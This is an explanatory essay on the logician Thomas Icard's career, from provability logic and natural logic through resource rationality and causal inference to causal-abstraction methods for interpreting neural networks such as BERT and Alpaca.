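# Thomas Icard: from logic and the philosophy of causation to the interpretability of neural networks

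## Training in logic and philosophy in Amsterdam and at Stanford, 2006 to 2014

Thomas Icard is a philosopher and logician at Stanford University who works on logic, reasoning, causation and the inner workings of neural networks. Stanford's official profile, *Thomas Icard*, lists him as the Clarence Irving Lewis Professor of Philosophy and, by courtesy, Professor of Computer Science. He also directs Stanford's Suppes Center for Logic and Philosophy of Science, and was previously a Moore Distinguished Scholar at Caltech and a Herbert Simon Fellow at Carnegie Mellon, according to Stanford Law School's speaker biography, *Thomas Icard*. An older page from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, *Thomas Icard*, lists him as an assistant professor in the same two fields. He is spending 2026-27 at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

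Much of his later work depends on causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the values of other variables. For example, a building's smoke detector switches on when there is smoke, and its sprinkler opens when the detector is on. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual rule, to see what changes as a result. Someone who presses the detector's test button intervenes on the detector, so the sprinkler opens but no smoke appears. Seeing that the detector has switched on by itself is good evidence of smoke, whereas forcing it on only shows what the detector causes.

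A neural network is a very large causal model. Each unit's value depends on the units that feed into it, and a researcher can overwrite that value and see how the output changes. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by finding its internal causes, and such interventions are among its main tools. Icard taught a Stanford computer science course on the subject in spring 2026, but his own training began in mathematical logic.

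### Provability logic

Icard studied for the Master of Logic in Amsterdam from 2006 to 2008, according to *Thomas Icard III*, his alumni page at the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC). He wrote his thesis under Lev Beklemishev and Dick de Jongh and defended it on 15 August 2008. Johan van Benthem, the logician who later advised his doctorate, sat on the committee.

The thesis belongs to provability logic, the study of what a mathematical theory can prove about its own proofs. Logicians write □A for "A has a proof in Peano Arithmetic", the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and ask which laws hold for □. One unsurprising law is that if "A implies B" and A both have proofs, so does B. The distinctive law, due to Martin Löb, is that arithmetic can prove "if A has a proof, then A" only when it can already prove A. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from the case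 where A is 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" amounts to a statement that arithmetic is consistent, so an arithmetic that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that a short list of such laws yields every general principle that arithmetic can prove about its own provability.

Icard (2008), in *Models of the Polymodal Provability Logic*, studied a richer system called GLP, which has an endless series of boxes, [0], [1], [2] and so on, for stronger and stronger notions of provability. Logicians usually study such logics through frames, which are diagrams of points and arrows. A boxed formula holds at a point when the formula inside the box holds at every point that the box's arrows reach from there. This method fails for GLP. Suppose a [1]-arrow runs from x to y. One axiom requires a [0]-arrow from x to y as well. Another then requires a [0]-arrow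 from y to itself, but Löb's law forbids such loops. GLP's frames therefore have no arrows for [1] or any higher box, which makes them useless.

Icard avoided the obstacle by using only formulas without variables and replacing frames with a topological space. Beklemishev had already used this variable-free fragment to measure the strength of arithmetical theories. The points of the space are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. Icard proved that the formulas true throughout the space are exactly those provable in the fragment. Fernández-Duque and Joosten (2013), in *Models of transfinite provability logic*, later extended the construction to series of boxes that continue past the first infinite ordinal.

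### Natural logic

Before finishing his doctorate at Stanford, Icard also worked on the logic of ordinary language. Researchers in that field usually translate a sentence into a formal language and reason there, whereas natural logic derives inferences directly from the form of the sentence. The best-known version of natural logic, the Monotonicity Calculus, began with van Benthem in 1986.

If every dog barks, then every poodle barks, because a speaker can replace the noun after "every" with a narrower one and the sentence stays true. The verb phrase can be replaced with a broader one, so if every dog barks, then every dog makes a noise. With "some", both the noun and the verb phrase can be replaced with broader terms, and with "no", both can be replaced with narrower ones. With "most", the verb phrase can be replaced with a broader one, but the noun can't be replaced with either a broader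 or a narrower one, since "most dogs bark" doesn't imply that most animals or most poodles bark.

The calculus becomes useful when such words are nested. *Recent Progress on Monotonicity* (Icard and Moss, 2014), written with the mathematician Lawrence Moss, works through the inference from "everything which sees every cat runs" to "everything which sees every animal moves". "Cat" is in the narrowing position of one "every", and the whole phrase "sees every cat" is in the narrowing position of another. The two reversals cancel, so the broader "animal" can replace "cat". "Runs" is in a broadening position, so "moves" can replace it. In general, an even number of reversals permits a broader term and an odd number a narrower one, so an algorithm can mark every position in a sentence from the sentence's grammar alone. Icard and Moss made the system precise and presented a completeness result for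 it, meaning that its rules can derive everything the markings make valid.

Many simple inferences do not fit this pattern. If every porcupine is nocturnal, then not every porcupine is diurnal. This follows because "nocturnal" and "diurnal" exclude each other, though neither is a narrower version of the other. Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning, two researchers in language processing, had built a program that tracked exclusion as well as inclusion. They described the method in *An extended model of natural logic* but did not fully work out its logical foundations. Icard (2012), in *Inclusion and Exclusion in Natural Language*, supplied them by adding six markings to the Monotonicity Calculus and proving the result sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

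The porcupine case shows what the extra markings do. If f(x) means "every porcupine is x", then f(x and y) is equivalent to f(x) and f(y) together, which monotonicity alone does not guarantee. Nothing is both nocturnal and diurnal, so f(nocturnal) and f(diurnal) could both be true only if every porcupine had an impossible property. As long as porcupines exist, that is false. "Every porcupine is nocturnal" therefore rules out "every porcupine is diurnal" and entails its contradictory, "not every porcupine is diurnal". With "some" in place of "every", the argument fails, because some porcupines could be nocturnal and others diurnal. The argument also depends on porcupines existing, since in standard logic "every unicorn is nocturnal" is true because there are no unicorns. Icard followed MacCartney and Manning in assuming that "every" implies existence, but noted that this was a choice about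 the word and that the calculus does not require it.

Natural logic captures only part of ordinary reasoning. On a standard test of whether one text follows from another, MacCartney and Manning's program had higher precision than a statistical system from Stanford but missed many more of the entailments. A hybrid of the two beat both, with a gain of 4% in accuracy. Icard and Moss illustrate the limitation with a floor made of teflon and coated in motor oil. People infer that the floor is slippery from what they know about teflon and oil, and no marking on the words can supply that knowledge. Icard and Moss also discuss psychological evidence, which they call suggestive but preliminary, that people find valid syllogisms harder when they need two monotonicity steps rather than one. Some years later, Icard used natural logic as test material in one of his first studies of a neural network.

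### The Algorithmic Mind

Even a perfect natural logic would give no reason to draw any of the inferences it shows to be valid. From "every dog barks," for example, it follows that every poodle barks, that every terrier barks, that every brown terrier barks, and so on without end.

*The Algorithmic Mind*, Icard's doctoral dissertation (2014), focused on this gap. It distinguished three questions: what follows from what, how a brain or a machine could carry out an inference, and why a reasoner would make one inference rather than another. Philosophers and logicians had written a great deal about the first question, and psychologists about the second. Icard thought the third had been neglected, although Alan Turing had remarked in 1950 that such choices separate a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, even though both may reason soundly. Icard treated inference as a kind of action, which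 is good to the extent that it serves the reasoner's goals. For example, a waiter with three plates learns who ordered two of them and concludes that the third guest gets the third plate. Countless other conclusions follow from what the waiter has heard, but this one helps the waiter give the food to the right person.

The waiter example comes from van Benthem, who was Icard's advisor. The readers were Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action; Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who works on probability and decision; and Noah Goodman, a cognitive scientist who later co-wrote several of the interpretability papers. Icard defended the thesis on 26 November 2013. The Amsterdam repository lists it as a University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis, but the title page shows that it was submitted at Stanford. The Amsterdam institute reprinted it in its own series in 2014.

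A reasoner who acts under uncertainty seems to need probabilities, but many philosophers doubted that a mind could hold them. Gilbert Harman objected in 1986 that there are far too many. Icard illustrates the objection with a room that may or may not contain a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink. Those five objects give 32 possible rooms and 80 conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a chair given a window. Building on earlier work in psychology, Icard replies that the mind needs only a process that generates examples, and need not store any of these numbers. The subjective probability of a chair is then the tendency of that process to generate rooms with chairs.

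He modelled the room with a Boltzmann machine, a small neural network with one unit per object and a weight on each of the ten connections between them. At each step the network picks a unit at random, adds up the weights from the other units that are on, and switches the chosen unit on with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is that sum. After enough steps, the units that are on make up one imagined room. To imagine rooms with a window and a lamp, one holds those two units on and lets the rest run. A chair then appears with probability 0.81, compared with 0.24 when the stove and the sink are held on instead. The same ten weights determine all 80 conditional probabilities.

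Incoherent human judgments are harder to explain. In experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people judged "A and B" more probable than A alone. Counting within a single set of samples cannot produce that result, since every imagined room with a stove and a sink is also a room with a stove. Icard suggests that people may build a different internal model for each question, or use the right model in the wrong way. That is possible, but he does not work it out.

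Sampling also has a cost, and this leads to the part of the dissertation that Icard has developed furthest since, most recently in a forthcoming book on resource rationality. The psychologist John Anderson had proposed in 1990 that a good way to predict how the mind performs a task is to work out the best way of performing it. He called this rational analysis. The trouble is that the best way often involves more computation than any brain could manage. Icard's amendment, boundedly rational analysis, is to charge for the computation. The score of a mental program π is

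φ(π) = φ(α_π) − C_π,

where φ(α_π) is the expected payoff of the choices the program leads to and C_π is the expected cost of running it. A crude method can beat an exact one on this measure if it is cheap enough.

Herbert Simon, who had founded the study of bounded rationality in the 1950s, argued that optimality is no guide to which strategies people use, because many strategies may do reasonably well at a task and we cannot tell from the task alone which of them people use. Icard accepts much of this. Except in very simple cases, nobody can prove that a program is the best possible one, so he compares short lists of candidates by simulation and looks for the best among those.

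One simulation compared agents that always draw the same number of samples with an agent that first considers how many to draw. Each run generated a random decision problem over five linked variables, with payoffs between 0 and 100 and a deduction per sample that averaged 1.5. Over 100,000 runs, agents averaged 65.6 if they always took one sample, 67.4 if they took two or three, and 61.1 if they took nine. The other agent used a rule of thumb, taking one sample when the deduction was large and up to fifteen when it was close to zero. It averaged 68.5, even though Icard subtracted the equivalent of one extra sample for consulting the rule. Without that subtraction, it averaged 70.6.

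The margin is small and Icard chose the thresholds by hand, so the result shows only that thinking about one's own thinking can be worth the extra thinking it takes. The result also raises a problem for his method. An analyst who compared only the fixed samplers would have concluded that two or three samples were optimal and missed a better agent, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding candidates.

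Icard approached the problem by asking what thinking is worth in general. The statistician Leonard Savage had raised this question in 1967 with the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the agent should simply bet on the correct digit, which is no help to someone who would have to calculate it. Icard proposed to value the calculation as decision theory values information, by how much it improves the expected result of the bet. Suppose a correct bet pays $10. A blind guess among ten digits is worth $1 on average and a certain answer is worth $10, so working out the digit makes sense only if the agent would do the work for less than $9. The same reasoning applies to drawing one more sample from one's own mind.

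But deciding whether to think also takes thought, and so does deciding whether to make that decision. If every such decision required its own full calculation, the reasoner would never begin. Icard concluded that we should expect very simple rules at this level, closer to his five-step rule of thumb than to an ideal calculation.

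## Research on bounded rationality and causation after the doctorate

### Rationality with limited computation

By the time Icard finished his dissertation, many cognitive scientists were modelling the mind as a Bayesian reasoner, which assigns every possibility a probability and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. People's judgments often match such a reasoner's conclusions. But the exact calculation is often more than any brain could carry out, a problem Icard had also found in Anderson's rational analysis, so it is unclear what the match confirms.

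In *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018), Icard proposed to judge such reasoners by a standard in line with the one in his dissertation. Researchers can then ask under what conditions an agent that meets this standard would also look Bayesian. He illustrated the proposal with costs inspired by thermodynamics. In a common model of this kind, an agent starts with default probabilities for its options and pays for moving away from them. If P₀(x) is the default probability of option x, U(x) is its payoff and α is the price of change, the best probabilities to end up with are

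P(x) ∝ P₀(x) · e^(U(x)/α).

If two options start out equally likely and one is worth a unit more than the other, the agent picks the better option 73% of the time when α is 1, almost always when α is 0.1, and only slightly more than half the time when α is 10.

Bayes' rule is the special case in which the options are hypotheses, α is 1, and the payoff of each hypothesis is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the evidence. The formula then multiplies each default probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, as Bayes' rule does. So an agent that limits how much it changes its mind can end up reasoning like a Bayesian, but only if the payoffs and the penalty for changing its mind take these forms. The result does not show whether they do in a real mind.

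### When it makes sense to choose at random

Bayesian decision theory leaves almost no role for chance in a good decision. If one option is worth 5 and another is worth 3, tossing a fair coin between them is worth 4. A random choice is worth an average of the options, which can't exceed the best of them, so tossing a coin is harmless only when the options are tied.

In *Why Be Random?* (2019), Icard accepted this argument and asked which of its assumptions real agents violate. One is that the agent has had time to work out the probabilities. A footballer taking a penalty can't calculate in time what the goalkeeper expects, but a random choice at least guarantees an even chance of picking the right side. Icard calls this rationale "banal but unassailable", though the kicker might have found a better option with more time.

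He was more interested in memory, because a limited memory can make random choices useful even to an agent that reasons perfectly. Suppose a driver will meet 35 stop signs at empty junctions. Driving through one carries a 10% chance of a fine of 20, so it costs 2 on average. Each stop causes more wear than the last, and K stops cost 1.1ᴷ in total. Stopping at every sign costs 28.1. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through three, which costs 27.1, but a driver with no memory of earlier signs can't follow it. Unless they choose at random, such a driver must always stop or never stop. Driving through each sign with probability 0.1 costs 27.4 on average, less than either.

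The gain from randomizing can be much larger when an agent has to learn. In another of Icard's examples, an agent watches a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with both equally likely at the start. It can remember only its current guess. The best rule without randomness is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% forever after. The agent is then right about 68% of the time after 100 flips, but the 99% coin eventually lands tails too, and by 500 flips the agent does hardly better than a random guess. A randomized rule based on work by Hellman and Cover in 1970 and 1971 avoids this problem. The agent still switches to 90% when it sees tails, but each later heads gives it a probability of about 0.03 of switching back. From a few dozen flips onwards, it is right about 77% of the time.

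The averaging argument fails here. After 500 flips, every agent that has the same memory but cannot randomize does about as well as guessing, so no mixture of such agents reaches 77%. The mathematics was half a century old, and Icard's contribution was to connect it with the philosophical case against randomness.

This is compatible with a theorem from computer science that chance adds no power to computation with very little memory. Most complexity theorists already believed this, and OpenAI proved it in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in "The Mathocalypse". The memory allowed in that theorem grows slowly with the length of the input, which would be enough to keep a running count of heads and tails, whereas Icard's agent has the same two states however many flips it sees.

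Icard also points to similar behaviour in pigeons. In experiments that Machado published in 1993, the birds pecked a left or a right key and earned more food the more evenly they produced every possible sequence of a given length. For sequences of one peck, strict alternation is perfect, and the pigeons learned it. For two pecks, they learned to repeat left, left, right, right. For three, the perfect solution is a repeating pattern of eight pecks, LLLRLRRR, and no pigeon found it. Instead, almost all of them came to peck in sequences that were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses. A limit on memory would explain this, though Icard concedes that the eight-peck pattern is also hard to discover.

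### The book and an objection

Icard develops the general theory in *Resource Rationality: Foundations of Cognitive Economy*, which is forthcoming from MIT Press and which he has posted as a preprint. Its central idea is that rational choice consists in using finite resources well. In a 2025 tutorial, also called *Resource Rationality*, Icard said the theory can be used to assess how well an agent thinks and to suggest hypotheses about how minds actually work.

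The second use is open to a serious objection. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published *Resource-rational analysis*, a long defence of the approach by the psychologists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), with replies from other researchers. One critic argued that a model can fit people's behaviour well without showing that they are rational. For example, people who act as though rare events were more common than they are may be choosing well from distorted probabilities, or badly from more accurate ones. A researcher who can adjust the distortion can explain the behaviour either way. The critic wanted models with every number fixed in advance, and said very few studies had used them.

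Defenders reply that optimality is a starting assumption for research. When people fall short of the predicted optimum, the researcher looks for a demand on mental resources that would explain the gap, adds it to the model and derives new predictions, which can also fail. This is a good answer only if the new predictions go beyond the behaviour that prompted the change. Icard's explanation of the pigeon results does not, because the results were already 26 years old.

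### Comparative probability

People often judge one thing more likely than another without having numbers in mind. Icard's main work in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of knowledge and belief, concerns the logic of these comparisons, and he did much of it with the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Some rules are obvious. If rain is more likely than snow, then "rain or fog" is more likely than "snow or fog", as long as only one of the three can happen. But in 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg constructed a set of comparisons among five outcomes that obeys all the obvious rules yet matches no assignment of probabilities. Icard argued in 2016 that such comparisons are irrational, because someone who acts on them can end up with bets sure to do worse than the ones they turned down.

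### Programs as causal models

Icard's dissertation described the mind as a process that generates imagined cases, and *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017) applied a similar idea to causation. Most causal models are systems of equations, and a prediction is a solution to all the equations at once, whereas a program runs in steps. Icard defined an intervention on a program as holding some of its variables at chosen values for the whole run, even if the program's instructions would have changed them.

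The two approaches can conflict. Suppose Alf has two neighbours, Bea and Cam. If he were in trouble, each would look once to see whether the other was already on the way and, if not, get ready and go. So if Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were already going, Cam would stay at home. Both statements seem true, and a four-line program makes them true. When the program starts with Alf in trouble and nobody helping, both neighbours form the intention to go before either sets off. When an intervention makes Bea go from the start, Cam sees her and never forms the intention.

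The usual equations can't make both statements true. If putting Alf in trouble leads to a solution in which Bea and Cam both go, then forcing Bea to go only sets her variable to the value it already had, and the same solution still works. Icard acknowledges that adding separate variables for what Bea does at each moment can make both statements true, but he argues that ordinary speakers leave out this timing and still understand each other. He thinks equations may often suit scientific explanation better, and he does not claim that programs capture causation better in general.

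*Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020), which Icard wrote with the computer scientist Duligur Ibeling, shows that a large class of programs respond to interventions exactly as systems of equations do. The class excludes circular influence, so it does not cover the example of Alf's neighbours, in which whether Bea goes depends on Cam and whether Cam goes depends on Bea.

Programs also make it easy to ask what would have happened in a particular case. Icard describes a race in which a tortoise starts one step ahead of a hare and moves one step at a time. At each moment the hare has a one in four chance of jumping, and a jump covers between one and seven steps. In one run the hare jumps one step at time 1 and three steps at time 3, when it draws level with the tortoise at position 4. To find out whether it would have caught up by then without the first jump, one keeps the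 random choices from the actual run, removes that jump and runs the program again. The hare reaches only position 3, so it would not have caught up. With the first jump removed, its chance of catching up by time 4 would have been 3/14.

### Pearl's hierarchy

The question about the hare belongs to the highest of three levels that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. The lowest level concerns what we observe, such as how often patients who take a drug recover. The middle level concerns interventions, such as how many would recover if doctors gave everyone the drug. The highest level concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. The facts at higher levels determine those at lower levels, and much of causal inference involves trying to infer higher-level facts from lower-level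 ones.

Icard sees this as a matter for logic, as in his 2024 talk *Causal Inference as a Logical Problem*. Asking whether all the facts at one level settle the facts at the next is like asking whether a set of axioms settles a further statement. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020), a report by Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard, proves that a lower level almost never settles a higher one. More precisely, the causal models in which this happens form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random would have probability zero of being among them.

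Two models from later work by Ibeling and Icard show how this happens. In the first, half of all patients recover with or without the drug, and the other half never recover. In the second, a quarter always recover, a quarter never do, a quarter recover only with the drug, and a quarter only without it. Under either model, a trial would find that half the patients in each group recover. Yet the drug does nothing in the first model, while in the second it cures a quarter of patients and harms another quarter. No experiment can distinguish the models, because nobody can both give the same patient the drug and withhold it.

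There are exceptions. If a drug cures everyone who takes it and nobody recovers without it, a trial does settle what would have happened to each patient. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) asked whether data could ever establish that a case is one of these exceptions. They count a hypothesis as verifiable if a series of statistical tests could keep the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit while becoming ever more certain to accept it if it is true.

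The answer comes from topology, the mathematics of nearness. Earlier work had shown that the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the "open" ones, meaning that if such a hypothesis is true of one set of probabilities, it is also true of every set close enough to it. Ibeling and Icard proved that the exceptional cases contain no open set, so every exceptional case has ordinary cases arbitrarily close to it. With the perfect drug, for example, no number of cures could rule out a failure rate of one in a billion.

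This holds even for a researcher who can run every experiment as often as they like and knows the order in time of all the variables. Any assumption strong enough to settle every counterfactual must therefore rest on something besides data, such as knowledge of how the mechanism works. Data can still narrow the possibilities. In the drug trial, for example, at most half of the patients could have recovered because of the drug. Someone who has a program's full code avoids the problem, since they can run it again with the same random choices and a single change.

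### What people count as the cause

When a lit match starts a forest fire, people say the match caused it and seldom mention the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Psychologists had found that people tend to pick out as the cause whatever is abnormal, either because it is unusual or because it breaks a rule. In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) explained this tendency by the way people imagine alternatives.

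Their proposal is that someone who asks whether C caused an effect imagines cases with C and cases without it, and imagines normal cases more often. In the cases without C, they check whether C was necessary: would the effect have failed to happen? In the cases with C, they check whether C was sufficient: would the effect have happened even if other conditions had varied? The causal strength of C is then

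(1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency,

where P(C) is the probability of imagining C, which rises with how normal C is.

Suppose a motion detector goes off only when two people are in the room. Billy comes in with probability 0.1 and Suzy with probability 0.9. One morning both come in and the detector goes off. Each was necessary, so necessity is 1 for both. Each was sufficient only if the other was there, so sufficiency is 0.9 for Billy and 0.1 for Suzy. Billy's causal strength is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and Suzy's is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If one person is enough to set off the detector, neither was necessary, because the other would have set it off anyway, and each was sufficient. Billy's strength then falls to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and Suzy's rises to 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

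The first half of this pattern was already familiar. The reversal was new, and none of the existing measures of causal strength that the three researchers examined predicted it. They tested it in two online experiments, recruiting 480 people for each. After they removed those who had misunderstood the story, 426 remained in the first experiment and 370 in the second. Each participant read one of four stories in one of four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a particular person or event had caused the outcome. In the first experiment, abnormal meant breaking a rule, as when Billy enters a room he is supposed to stay out of. In the second, it meant being statistically unlikely. The average ratings were:

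| Kind of norm | Causes | Abnormal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Both needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rule | Either enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical | Both needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Statistical | Either enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

All four differences were in the predicted direction and statistically significant. The reversal is hard to reconcile with a popular rival explanation, that people call a rule-breaker the cause because they blame that person. Blame should raise the ratings in both kinds of story, yet Billy's rating went down when either person was enough. Blame may still have some effect. When both causes were needed, the rule-breaker's rating rose less in the one story with a good outcome, and Icard and his co-authors suggest that people may be reluctant to credit wrongdoers with good results.

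The reversal was under one point on the seven-point scale in both experiments, and almost a quarter of the participants in the second failed the comprehension check and were excluded. The results fit the formula, but, as Icard and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments did not test directly whether people reach their judgments by sampling imagined cases. What the characters in the stories know could also affect participants' judgments. Earlier studies had often neglected this, so Kirfel and Lagnado controlled for it in their own test of the measure, *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*.

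## The first interpretability papers with Geiger, Potts and Goodman, 2021 to 2024

The counterfactual questions that data usually can't settle are easy to answer for a neural network, since anyone with its weights can run it again with a single change. But a network has far too many internal values for the answers to mean much one at a time. In the Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, Icard's collaborators note that going through all of a network's arithmetic would not show whether it treats different groups fairly. They wanted a much simpler causal model that still described the network correctly.

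### How the collaboration began

Noah Goodman had read Icard's dissertation, and in 2015 the two wrote a paper on how a reasoner with limited resources decides which causes to consider. Atticus Geiger, a doctoral student, and the linguist Christopher Potts came to the subject through language. In 2019 they and two co-authors built MQNLI, a test of inference between sentences with several quantifiers, using an implementation of MacCartney and Manning's natural logic to determine the correct answers. In 2020 Geiger, Potts and a different co-author used interchange interventions to study how networks handle inferences involving negation.

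Icard joined Geiger and Potts for a paper published in 2021. Its acknowledgements mention Goodman, who was a co-author from 2022. Geiger, one of Icard's students, completed a doctorate in linguistics in 2024.

### Testing a causal model of a network

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out a three-step method. A researcher proposes a simple causal model that might explain a network's behaviour, looks for parts of the network that might correspond to the model's variables, and tests this mapping with interchange interventions. Each intervention replaces the state of part of the network on one input with the state that part has on another input.

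Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores the sum somewhere, and then adds z. The stored sum would then be 3 on the input (1, 2, 3), where the output is 6, and 9 on the input (4, 5, 6). If a researcher copies what the network stored at that place on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the output should change to 9 + 3 = 12. If the output stays at 6, the place has no effect on the answer, at least for these inputs. An output of 9 would suggest that the place holds only the first number, since 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

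One successful swap proves little, because whole numbers from 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching interventions have matching effects, only if every swap gives the predicted output. The same must hold for swaps at the place that stores z.

Many researchers at the time relied on probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal state. Geiger and colleagues used a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, to show how a probe can mislead. One of its three hidden units holds x + y, another holds z, and the third holds x + y + z, but the output copies only the third. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first unit, although that unit has no effect on the output. An interchange intervention on that unit would leave the output unchanged.

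The main experiment used MQNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The two sentences in this example contradict each other if some baker is angry. The paper cites Icard's work with Moss, among others, for the natural logic behind the test. The training set contained only as many examples as a simple symbolic program would need to solve the rest.

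Two networks learned the training examples almost perfectly. On new sentences, an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, scored 46.3%. A network based on BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a lot of text, scored 88.5%. BERT may have done better because it had learned something like natural logic, a method of working out how matching phrases such as "stale bread" and "bread" are related and combining those relations into an answer.

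To test this, Geiger and colleagues proposed 13 causal models, each with the relation between one pair of matching words or phrases as its only intermediate variable. They tried dozens of places where BERT might store each relation. At each place they took 1,000 items that the network had answered correctly and ran all one million swaps between them. No causal model predicted every result, so they looked for the largest group of items in which every swap gave the predicted result. A group counted only if the causal model predicted that at least one of its swaps would change the answer.

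The causal model for the relation between the objects of the two sentences, such as "bread" and "stale bread", matched BERT best, holding on 383 of the 1,000 items. The model for negation came next with 214, and the others held on between 55 and 141. For the LSTM, no causal model held on more than 25.

This is evidence of only a partial match. The search selected the most favourable place and group of items, although the LSTM had the same selection and still scored near zero. It is also unclear exactly what BERT stored, because the causal model still held on 372 items when the researchers made the variable also depend on the subject noun of the first sentence. Even so, the interventions were much more selective than probes, which detected the relation between the objects almost everywhere they were applied.

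### Training a network to match a causal model

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned the test into a training method. In interchange intervention training, the researcher makes a swap in the network and the matching swap in the causal model, then adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to the causal model's.

A network can fail to match a causal model even when all its answers are right. One of their examples computes "A and B", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units:

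h₁ = 0.45A + 0.05B and h₂ = 0.05A + 0.5B.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1. The sum is 1.05 when A and B are both true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so all four answers are correct. Now suppose the first unit is meant to store A and the second B. When only A is true, the first unit has the value 0.45. We can copy this value into the run where only B is true and the second unit has the value 0.5. A and B are now both true in the causal model, so the output should be "true", but the sum is 0.95 and the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, and a single training update corrects them all.

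A harder test used images of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit indicated which of the other three the network should report. If it was from 0 to 3, for example, the correct answer was the top-right digit. The training images never had certain digits in certain positions, such as a 2 at the top right. A network with standard training scored 99.1% on the training images and 0% on the test images. Interchange intervention training raised the test score to 93.9%. A simpler method, adding training images made by exchanging digits between existing ones, reached 90.9%.

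The new method's gain depended on swaps between positions, which could move the internal state for a 2 from the bottom left to the top right. Without those swaps, the test score was 0.09%. The method's advantage over extra data was clearer on MQNLI. Both approaches brought BERT close to perfect accuracy there, but the network trained on extra data matched the causal model poorly, meaning that it did not reach its answers in the way the researchers had proposed.

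### Variables spread over many neurons

Retraining doesn't help a researcher who wants to understand a network as it is. The search for a mapping in the 2021 paper had two weaknesses. It tried possible locations one by one, and it relied on each variable having its own neurons. But a network can spread a variable over many neurons that also carry parts of other variables.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, addressed both with distributed alignment search. The method treats the values of n neurons as a point in n-dimensional space and allows a variable to lie along any direction in it. Suppose the neurons have values b on the input under study and s on the other input, and v is a direction of length 1. An interchange intervention along v changes b to

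b + (v·s − v·b)v.

This replaces the part of b along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. The search adjusts the directions step by step until the swaps agree with the causal model as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed.

Another network for "A and B" shows why this helps. Its hidden units are approximately h₁ = 0.94A − 0.34B and h₂ = 0.34A + 0.94B, and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. Each unit mixes A and B, so swapping a single unit can give the wrong answer. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees gives one axis that measures exactly A and another that measures exactly B, and every swap along them gives the right answer.

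The researchers first tried the method on a small network that takes two pairs of objects as input. It outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed causal model checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Distributed alignment search found a mapping for which 100% of swaps gave the predicted output, compared with 60% for the best mapping from a search over groups of neurons. The researchers also could not split the part of the network that represented "the first pair matches" into a part for each object, so the network seemed to have learned the relation itself.

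In a second experiment, a BERT model judged sentence pairs that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The search again reached 100% for a variable that recorded whether the first word entailed the second, but that variable split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. BERT had stored the two words side by side and had not yet computed how they were related, which shows that even a perfect score does not establish what a direction represents.

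There were other reasons for caution. The scores came from the same data the researchers had used to find the directions. The researchers also ran the search on untrained networks, where there was nothing meaningful to find. The search failed on small networks, but scores rose when the hidden layer was very large, because a large random network has so many directions that some fit by chance.

### The Alpaca study

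The next step was a much larger model. Alpaca is a language model with seven billion parameters that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, gave it an amount of money and told it to answer "yes" only if the amount lay between two bounds. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers extended the search so that it also learned how many dimensions each variable needed, and used it to compare four causal models. All four would solve the task perfectly, but swaps in Alpaca agreed with some of them much more often than with others:

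| What the causal model works out first | Share of swaps that agreed | Share with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two bounds as a single interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

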